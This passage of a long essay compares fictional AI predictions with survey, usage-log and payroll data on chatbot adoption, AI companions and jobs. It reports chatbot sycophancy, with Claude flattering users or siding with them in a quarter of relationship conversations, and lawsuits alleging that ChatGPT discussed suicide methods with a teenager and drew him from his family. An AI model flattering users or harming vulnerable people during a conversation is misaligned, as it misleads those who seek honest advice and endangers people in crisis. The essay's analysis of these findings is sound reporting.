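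The Computer History Museum in California ranks the story among the most prescient in science fiction, but points out that the real internet is decentralised and that no single entity owns it. This is a little unfair to Leinster, whose story has many tanks, all linked. The contrast also holds better for the web than for chatbots. A web search sends people to sites run by thousands of different people, while a chatbot's answer comes from one company's machines, and that company decides what to refuse, as the Logics Company does.

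### A billion users in under four years

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage that it had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives two figures from the period in between.

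| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", so it seems to cover all the company's products, not only ChatGPT. It is about one person in seven worldwide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two numbers aren't comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but isn't a weekly user in most weeks.

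OpenAI itself had hoped to grow faster and reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

Surveys give a better idea of how many people in one country use AI, but they disagree. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. A Pew Research Center survey published in June 2026 put AI chatbot use at 49%, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

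The share of people who used something in the past week should be lower than the share who use it at all, but here it is 16 points higher. That gap is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on a survey of 1,505 people is about two and a half points. The most likely reason is that people understood the questions differently. Rainie and Anderson reported use of named products, including Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software, and Meta AI, which appears inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Someone who asks Meta AI a question while messaging a friend may not think of that as using a chatbot. Southern also reports that 60% of adults read AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and some of them may have told the Elon researchers that they used Gemini. So about half of American adults use something they call a chatbot, and closer to two-thirds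 use a language model, whatever they call it.

Heavy use of AI hasn't made people fond of it. In the Elon survey, 36% of users under 30 had built their own AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them, compared with 20% of all users. Yet in the Pew study, young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*). The public in Asimov's fiction dislikes robots and gets them banned, whereas today's public uses AI despite being uneasy about it.

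### Speed, price and owners

None of these stories shows the machine being introduced. Leinster's narrator says everybody already has a logic, and Multivac has been running for decades. A reader would have had no reason to expect hundreds of millions of people to take up a new kind of machine within three years. Leinster did anticipate part of the reason, since his logic grew out of a familiar household appliance. But a repairman had to install one in each home, while ChatGPT ran on devices people already owned.

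Leinster also did not predict that most users would pay nothing. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen was paying. By then the company had begun selling advertising. Leinster never mentions what a home logic costs, though the public one in a restaurant takes a coin. He could have guessed at free access, because American radio in 1946 was free to listeners and funded by advertising.

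Each of the three fictional machines has a single owner. The government owns Multivac, the Logics Company owns the logics, and U.S. Robots makes the robots. In May 2026, by contrast, American adults were using assistants from several companies: 43% had used ChatGPT in the past week, 38% Gemini, 19% Copilot, 13% Meta AI and 9% Anthropic's Claude, with Grok and the Chinese DeepSeek behind them. Two adults in five had used more than one. ChatGPT's lead is larger in time spent than in number of users. OpenAI says people spend four times as long on it as on the next largest AI app.

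In Leinster's story, Joe can remove every filter because there is only one network. With several companies, a failure at one leaves the others' filters working, but a user can also try another chatbot if one refuses a request. Some developers publish models that people can run on their own computers, and shutting down a central system like Leinster's tank would not stop those.

### The grades

"A Logic Named Joe" gives no date, although its narrator talks about the twentieth century as if it were over, so its predictions of infallible answers and a single company count as not yet due rather than as misses. The attendants in "The Last Question" also count as not yet due, because Asimov put them in 2061. None of the hits is flagged as a self-fulfilling forecast. The Computer History Museum says that direct influences of science fiction on technology are difficult to find.

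| Machine | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivac | One government computer decides the American election of 2008 | Users | Miss | |
| Multivac | Only trained attendants can question the computer, in 2061 | Users | Not yet due | |
| Multivac | A pocket device puts questions to a distant giant computer | Form | Hit | |
| Multivac | The pocket device is about 20,000 years away | Date | Miss | |
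| Household robot | A robot can look after a child, by 1996 in *I, Robot* (1982 in the original "Robbie") | Capability | Miss | |
| Household robot | Robots can do a nursemaid's work before they can talk | Capability | Miss | |
| Household robot | Most governments ban robots from Earth, 2003–2007 | Social response | Miss | |
| Logic | People ask in plain language and get a solution to their own problem | Capability | Hit | |
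| Logic | The answers are always right | Capability | Not yet due | |
| Logic | The machine is a screen with keys, connected to distant stores of information | Form | Hit | |
| Logic | Everybody has one | Users | Partial hit | |
| Logic | People ask it about their marriages and money | Users | Hit | |
| Logic | Filters refuse dangerous questions | Social response | Hit | Already under way |
| Logic | When the filters fail, ordinary people use the answers to commit crimes | Social response | Partial hit | |
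| Logic | Society depends on the network too much to switch it off | Social response | Partial hit | |
| Logic | One company runs the whole service | Form | Not yet due | |
| Logic | When all this happens | Date | Too vague to score | |

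## Companionship: fictional partners and real companion chatbots

Leinster's characters took their marriage problems to a machine, while other writers imagined machines as friends or spouses. The real counterpart is the companion chatbot, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI sell such chatbots. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some of its users treat it as a friend.

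### Four fictional companions

In Asimov's "Robbie" (1940), eight-year-old Gloria Weston's best friend is her family's robot nursemaid, who never tires of hearing *Cinderella*. Her mother wants him out of the house. She says he has no soul and nobody knows what he may be thinking, and she complains that Gloria won't play with other children. The Westons paid half a year's income for Robbie when owning a robot was fashionable, but the neighbours have since turned against robots. Gloria's father gives in and sends Robbie back to the factory, and the dog they buy instead doesn't console her.

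Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is set in a near-future Los Angeles, which viewers usually date to about 2025. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, buys an operating system that talks to him through an earpiece and names itself Samantha. They fall in love. His ex-wife is appalled, but a colleague invites the couple on a double date. Near the end, Samantha tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave because they have outgrown human company.

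"The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), a novella by the American writer Ted Chiang, is about digients, software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn as slowly as children. The company that makes them sells them as pets, then closes when sales fall, and most owners switch theirs off. Ana, a former trainer at the company, keeps hers. When the public moves to a newer virtual world, the few remaining owners need money to rewrite the digients' software for it. The best offer comes from a firm that wants copies it can train as sexual partners.

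"Be Right Back" (2013) is an episode of *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's British television series about technology. After Martha's partner Ash dies in a car crash, a friend signs her up for a service that imitates him from his messages and social media posts. Martha uploads their private emails and videos, and the service begins to phone her in his voice. It then suggests an expensive upgrade, an artificial Ash who arrives in a box. He is never quite like the real Ash, but she can't get rid of him, and years later he lives in the attic.

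Of the four, "Be Right Back" had a real counterpart soonest. Roman Mazurenko, a young man from Belarus, died in 2015 after a car hit him in Moscow. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a small AI company, trained a chatbot on thousands of his text messages and released it in 2016. Kuyda had seen the episode and told *The Verge* that she wasn't sure whether such a bot helps people let go or only keeps a dead person in the attic. Her company went on to make Replika. The imitation of Ash in text is therefore a hit, but Kuyda's knowledge of the episode is good reason to flag it as self-fulfilling. The copied voice is also a hit, since software can now clone a voice from a short recording, but nobody sells a body like the one in the episode.

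### How many people have an AI companion

In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) opens by reporting that 33% "said they had an AI companion". Later, the article gives 33% as the share who had used AI as a companion, alongside 82% who had used it to look up information and 68% who had asked it for advice. The later wording is a weaker claim, because it could include people who had used a chatbot as a companion only once.

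Almost half of the Australians who used AI this way rated the companionship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles, and a medium rating was the most common in most countries. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, so respondents there were not randomly drawn from the population. Young people who answer online surveys may well use more AI than those who don't.

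Elon University's figure for American adults, 27%, covers even more than companionship. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, describe how the polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 online adults in May 2026 to find 1,000 whom the researchers could call companion users. The screening question was "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?", and people could tick as many answers as they liked. Seven of the answers counted:

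- to amuse or entertain themselves
- to share thoughts and experiences
- to ask for advice on personal matters, such as relationships
- for companionship when lonely
- to discuss feelings or things on their minds
- to role-play situations they might face
- for romantic chat

Respondents had to tick only one option to be counted in the 27%. The most common by far was entertainment, ticked by 66% of the group, so someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would qualify. The university's news release, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on the rise of AI companions* (2026), nevertheless describes all 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI.

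The narrower answers are more informative. In the full report by Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Because companion users were 27% of online adults, these groups make up about 8%, 5% and 2% of all online adults. *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll by the research firm Verasight, asked 1,000 adults a plainer question, "Have you ever used AI companion apps?", and 35% said yes.

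| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, ages 15–22, 16 countries | Had used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Elon, US adults online | Any of the seven uses in six months | 27% |
| Elon | Consider their AI a friend | about 8% |
| Elon | Used AI when lonely | about 5% |
| Elon | Used AI for romantic chat | about 2% |
| Verasight, US adults | Had ever used a companion app | 35% |
| Verasight | Call themselves frequent users of one | 8% |

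Two quite different questions both give a figure of 8% for something most people would recognise as companionship. That is still a very large number of people, but less than a third of the headline figure.

Surveys of teenagers have the same problem. The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) covers a poll by the American charity Common Sense Media, in which more than seven in ten US teenagers had used an AI companion. The headline's third is the share who had discussed something important with an AI instead of a person, and about half of all respondents saw the bots as tools rather than friends. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey for the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of young people across 11 countries had one. Most of that group found it easier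 to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. The share was lower, at 15%, when the Rithm Project asked about relationships with "personified AI" characters, KEYT reported.

*Her* was right that romances with AI would be rare. In the film, Theodore and his friend Amy discuss an article that calls romances with operating systems statistically rare. Real romances with chatbots involve only about one online adult in forty, even counting those who were only playing.

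### Why the companies' own records look so different

AI companies' usage data show little emotional use of chatbots. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play another 0.4%. One of the study's co-authors, writing in the newsletter Forklightning, used the 1.9% figure to reject a *Harvard Business Review* article's claim that therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI. The article had relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to write about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it for a recipe.

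Anthropic found much the same for its chatbot, Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations, which software sorted without anyone reading them. The software classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that the user had come for advice about people, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

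A quarter of adults can be companion users even if only one message in fifty is personal, because the surveys measure the share of people and the logs measure the share of messages or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in six months. If 270 of them send seven personal messages each and the other 730 send none, 1,890 of the 100,000 messages are personal, or 1.9%. A survey of the same people would report 27%.

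*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversation histories, found that the share of participants who had at some point used ChatGPT as a companion rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, although they mostly used it as an adviser or assistant. Companionship often develops out of other uses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an academic paper with the same title as Elon's report, examined donated chat histories and found that 47.8% of users who had not named companionship as their main purpose had at least one companion-like conversation. Interviewers for *Digital Companionship* (2025) saw users of both ChatGPT and Replika move back and forth between companionship and other uses. Anthropic also observed long coaching conversations gradually turning into companionship.

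Differences in what gets counted explain the rest of the gap. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, and people who want it mostly use other services, whose logs neither study covers. Software that sorts messages by topic may also classify a request for help with a letter to an estranged brother as writing. The logs are good evidence that companionship is a small part of what general assistants do, but they provide little information about how much it matters to the people who use them that way. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of a more recent sample of conversations, and that 12% of those conversations were about relationships. These relationship conversations made up under 1% of the sample, but they included some with people deciding whether to leave a husband.

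### Loneliness and dependence

Gloria's mother feared that a machine friend would keep her daughter away from other children. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, which is consistent with her fear. But lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people.

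Randomized trials address self-selection by assigning people to use a chatbot. Their results so far depend a good deal on what the chatbot is compared with and how long the comparison lasts.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. They measured how people felt immediately afterwards. A University of British Columbia experiment, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, found a much larger difference between chatbots and people. Students who talked with other students became about 9% less lonely, compared with about 2% for those who talked with a chatbot. One plausible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend.

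*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a longer trial, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 adults. Each participant used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice, on personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. In all groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is not an experimental result, because participants chose their own hours. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

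The trial that bears most directly on *Her* is Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a language model to seek a relationship with its users more or less strongly, and tested the versions on 3,532 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the conversations less but became more attached, a pattern also seen in nicotine addiction. Their emotional health didn't measurably improve.

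None of these effects is large. For comparison, Gallup's figures show that young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a close relationship with a parent or carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those with none of these. Even among Elon's companion users, 59% would rather talk to friends and family, 11% would rather talk to AI, and most of the rest value both similarly. Mrs Weston's fear is too strong for most people, though she may have been right about the heaviest users. The trials can't yet separate the chatbot's effect on those users from whatever drew them to it.

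### The missing company in *Her*

Jonze's *Her* was mostly right that people would become attached to AI. In Elon University's survey, 36% of companion users feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 39% say that AI understands them better than most people do. The film also gave its AI companion a voice, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that people used audio for most of the exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, although much of the contact on companion apps is still typed. The match on voice may partly reflect the film's own influence, because OpenAI's chief executive invoked *Her* in 2024 when the company launched a voice mode with a voice resembling that of Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the film's AI.

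But Samantha can refuse Theodore. She gets jealous, picks quarrels, has projects of her own and finally leaves him. Real companion chatbots are far more compliant. In Elon's survey, 35% of companion users said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user excessively, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. In one common pattern, Claude accepted that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's side. A later model halved the rate in a stress test, but chatbots still disagree with users less often than people do. This difference fits Hermann's argument that drama decides what fictional machines are like, since a partner who always agreed would give the film little conflict.

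Element Software, the firm that sells the operating system in *Her*, plays no part in the film after the sale. It doesn't charge Theodore a monthly fee, show him advertisements or change Samantha's personality to satisfy a regulator. This is more an omission than a false prediction, since a love story can reasonably leave out the business side. The ending does make a false prediction. Samantha leaves by choice, whereas real companion chatbots disappear when a company runs out of money, gives up on them or has a better product to sell.

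- In February 2023, Replika's makers removed erotic role-play, which had been a selling point of the paid version, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Users said that their partners had become cold overnight, and the moderators of their Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing customers the next month.
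- In September 2023 a companion app called Soulmate shut down altogether. Some users held farewells, and others tried to recreate their companions on rival apps.
- In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of Moxie, a $799 robot friend for children aged 5 to 10, ran out of funding. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so parents had to explain to small children that their friend was about to stop talking.
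- In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Protests followed within hours, and the company quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For a service of ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people.

Chiang predicted this better than Jonze. His digients are well made and their owners love them, but they depend on a company and a platform that both fail for ordinary commercial reasons. He also foresaw that most owners would lose interest and only a devoted few would remain. When Elon University asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% not at all. Chiang's predictions were already plausible in 2010, since Sony had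 stopped making its robot dog, Aibo, in 2006 and many people had abandoned their Tamagotchis.

The owners in Chiang's story pool their own money to save the digients. Moxie's owners came closest to keeping their companions running themselves, because Embodied released software before it closed that let people run the robot from a home computer. GPT-4o's admirers could only petition, since OpenAI kept the model. Chiang was right that sexual companions would be worth money, as Replika's paid version showed, but companies sold them directly to users instead of trying to buy companions that people already had, as the sex company in his story does.

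Brooker also understood the business model better than Jonze did. The service in "Be Right Back" moves Martha from text to voice to a body, and each step costs more. Software companies were already giving away basic versions and charging for upgrades in 2013, so this correct forecast also needs a caveat.

### Mothers, courts and legislatures

In Isaac Asimov's "Robbie", George Weston believes his daughter Gloria misses her robot, Robbie, because she thinks of him as a person. He expects her to forget Robbie once she sees that robots are only steel, copper and electricity, so he takes her to a factory. She sees Robbie at work there, runs to him and is nearly run over by a tractor.

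Lawmakers in New York and California have adopted something like Weston's theory. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. It also requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and lets injured people sue. For users the company knows to be minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and limits on sexual content. Chinese regulators published draft rules in December 2025 that would require companies to prompt users to pause after two hours.

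The reminders may prevent some confusion, but as in Asimov's story, people seem able to become attached without being confused. Theodore always knows that Samantha is an AI, and most real users know that their chatbots are too. One person told researchers at Elon University that AI had no real concern for its users but was "good at making me feel like it does".

Isaac Asimov's "Robbie" gets the danger of a robot companion wrong. Mrs Weston's fears turn out to be groundless, because Robbie can't harm a child and saves Gloria's life. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become absorbed in conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. The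 parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and drawn him away from his family. The courts have not ruled that a chatbot caused either death. But OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind people have with companions. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025.

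American opinion is closer to Mrs Weston's distrust of Robbie than to her husband's approval. In a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, more respondents said that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said that they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Yet the laws are mild by Asimov's standards. In the version of "Robbie" in *I, Robot*, New York has just banned robots from its streets between sunset and sunrise. The real New York allows companion chatbots to operate at any hour, provided they tell users every three hours that they are chatbots.

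### The grades

*Her* is graded against 2025, the date viewers usually give it. "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" and "Be Right Back" have no date.

| Work | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robbie" | A young child's best friend is a robot | Users | Partial hit | |
| "Robbie" | A parent objects that the machine keeps the child from other children | Social response | Hit | |
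| "Robbie" | A child with a machine friend stops playing with others | Social response | Partial hit | |
| "Robbie" | Knowing that it is a machine doesn't end the attachment | Social response | Hit | |
| "Robbie" | The companion can't harm a child | Capability | Miss | |
| "Robbie" | Local governments restrict the machines | Social response | Partial hit | |
| *Her* | A program converses well enough for someone to fall in love with it | Capability | Hit | |
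| *Her* | People talk to their companion aloud | Form | Partial hit | Self-fulfilling |
| *Her* | Romances with software exist but are rare | Users | Hit | |
| *Her* | The companion has wants of its own and refuses things | Form | Miss | |
| *Her* | Companions leave because they have outgrown people | Social response | Miss | |
| *Her* | All this happens by about 2025 | Date | Partial hit | |
| "Lifecycle" | Most owners lose interest and a devoted few remain | Users | Hit | Already under way |
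| "Lifecycle" | The company or its platform fails and strands the owners | Social response | Hit | Already under way |
| "Lifecycle" | Owners organise to keep their companions running | Social response | Partial hit | |
| "Lifecycle" | A sex business pays to copy people's companions | Social response | Not yet due | |
| "Lifecycle" | Digital beings need years of upbringing | Capability | Not yet due | |
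| "Be Right Back" | A chatbot imitates a dead person from his messages | Capability | Hit | Self-fulfilling |
| "Be Right Back" | It copies his voice from recordings | Capability | Hit | |
| "Be Right Back" | It gets a lifelike body | Form | Not yet due | |
| "Be Right Back" | The company sells it in ever more expensive stages | Form | Hit | Already under way |
| "Be Right Back" | The bereaved can neither accept the copy nor give it up | Social response | Too vague to score | |

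## Work: fictional replacement and the measured effects on jobs

People use chatbots for companionship far less than for work. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that only about 35% of weekday conversations are personal. In fiction about machines at work, the machines usually end up replacing people, and four works tell that story in different ways.

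### Four ways to lose a job

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory on a remote island makes robots out of artificial flesh and ships them worldwide. The robots type letters and do heavy labour. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years they will produce so much wheat and cloth that goods will have no price and nobody will need to work. Instead, workers attack the robots, governments arm them, and people with nothing left to do stop having children. The robots finally kill everyone except a builder who still works with his hands.

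Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Player Piano* (1952) after several years in public relations at General Electric. In his America, engineers automated the factories while the workers were away at a world war, and the workers never got their jobs back. Rudy Hertz was such a good machinist that engineers recorded his movements on tape and used the tape to run the lathes without him. Machines then took over routine office work too. Only engineers and managers have real jobs, while everyone else has a television, a washing machine and a place in the army or a public-works corps. Rebels wreck the machines in one city, and soon afterwards some of them are happily repairing a drinks dispenser. Vonnegut's foreword calls the novel "a book about what could be", which gives him less reason than Le Guin to object to readers checking it as a forecast.

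In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), Adolph Knipe, an engineer and failed short-story writer, builds a computer that writes fiction. The operator presses buttons for genre, theme and literary style, and gets a novel in about fifteen minutes. Knipe then offers established authors money for life if they stop writing and let him put their names on the machine's work, and most sign. After a year, the machine is producing at least half of all new fiction in English.

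Marshall Brain, the American founder of the website HowStuffWorks, published *Manna* online in 2003. In the story, a burger chain installs software that talks to its staff through headsets. It tells them which bin to empty and where to find the bags, and they say "OK" after each step. The workers need almost no training, so they are easy to replace. Later, robots that can see take over the work itself, and the unemployed end up in cheap government housing. Brain contrasts their lives with those in an Australian community that shares what its robots produce.

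### What payroll records show

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of the work that a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service rank high.

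Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. This is very different from the America Vonnegut imagined. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. If those jobs had kept pace with the others, there would be 110, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

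The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Fiction nearly always shows a machine replacing someone who already has the job, as it does with Rudy Hertz, but in the payroll records workers like him are still employed.

It is less certain that AI caused this. Exposed occupations were already on a different path from the rest before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for that, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9, and with further adjustments it is no longer clearly different from zero. Something else may be hurting young graduates, or AI may mainly affect the work graduates do. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Two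 findings point towards AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than for help.

A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), is more reassuring. It found that using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. It linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who had started using chatbots with similar people who hadn't. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those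 that didn't.

Both studies find that young people are losing ground in exposed occupations, but they reach different conclusions about AI's part in it. The Danish study has data on which workplaces use AI, which the Stanford study lacks, but it can't detect an effect that hits users and non-users alike. For example, a firm without chatbots might put off hiring because it expects to buy them, or lose business because its clients now use them. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. I think the Danish result is good evidence against chatbots being the main cause of the decline up to 2024, but it provides little evidence about the next eighteen months, when the American gap kept growing.

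Monthly employment figures can't settle the question either. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because people left the labour force. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, so the whole shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs comes to about 1% of employment, spread over three and a half years. An effect that small can't be detected in a monthly total that changes for many other reasons. The total does show that the mass unemployment of *Player Piano* and *Manna* hasn't begun. Investment in AI is even helping factories, which added 13,000 jobs that month.

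### Office work before manual work

Vonnegut's hero, Paul Proteus, explains that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle and the second devalued routine mental work, and wonders whether a third will devalue human thinking. This is a good outline of the twentieth century. Automatic machine tools and industrial robots took over much skilled factory work, and office computers then eliminated most typing and filing jobs. Vonnegut was partly describing existing technology, since General Electric had been recording machinists' movements to control machine tools in the 1940s.

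Language models began with desk work rather than manual work. One widely used estimate, which Anthropic compares with actual use of Claude, is that they could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration. Computing and mathematics account for about 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs, while driving, cooking and building make up a smaller share of use than of jobs. Image-making was also exposed early, because image generators reached the public a few months before ChatGPT. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers who offered writing and editing on the website Upwork earned about 5% less after ChatGPT's release. Designers also lost income after the image generators appeared.

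The robot typist in *R.U.R.* was therefore a better guess than the robot labourer. Moravec's paradox and the large supply of existing text explain this, as they do the rise of chatbots. In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, engineers had to choose the machinist Hertz and record his movements at a lathe, which he knew about and was proud of. AI developers instead used what programmers and journalists had already put online, mostly without asking them.

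### Tasks before whole jobs

An occupation consists of many tasks, and a machine that can do some of them changes the job without ending it. A lawyer's AI can draft a contract, but somebody still has to find out what the client wants and negotiate with the other side. All four stories skip the stage in which machines do only part of a job, or pass through it quickly.

Anthropic's index separates conversations in which people hand a whole task to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) puts collaborative use at 52% on the Claude website, down from 57% in January 2025. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more, and Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automation in 2025.

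In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work rather than taking time off.

People still hope for what Domin promised in *R.U.R.* When Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an AI economy would be like in ten years, just over half wanted it to take the tedious parts of their work and leave them more free time. So far, employers have kept most of the gains. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave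 them more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

Vonnegut's Bud Calhoun, an inventor, builds a gadget that does his own job, and the company abolishes the job. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that two-thirds of the 58 companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described somebody losing a job because the position was eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's rules. The companies are Anthropic's customers, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, says the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Still, these employers describe the same pattern that appears in the payroll records.

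None of the four writers considered that companies train their future experts in junior posts. If nobody hires beginners, there will eventually be no experts like Rudy Hertz whose work can be recorded. Some law firms in Anthropic's interviews now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors still learn to recognize a bad contract.

### Software as the boss

*Manna* is the only one of the four in which software manages people before machines replace them, and Brain was right about that. Algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, times, monitors or evaluates people's work, is already common. An OECD survey published in 2025, covering managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition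 is broad enough to include a program that draws up a weekly rota. Although managers have reason to think well of tools they use, almost two-thirds of those whose firms had them reported some concern, such as not knowing who was responsible for a bad decision.

Brain's headset was close to existing technology. By 2003, some warehouses used recorded voices to send workers from shelf to shelf, and the workers confirmed each item aloud. Brain moved the idea to a restaurant and imagined that the software would give every other instruction as well.

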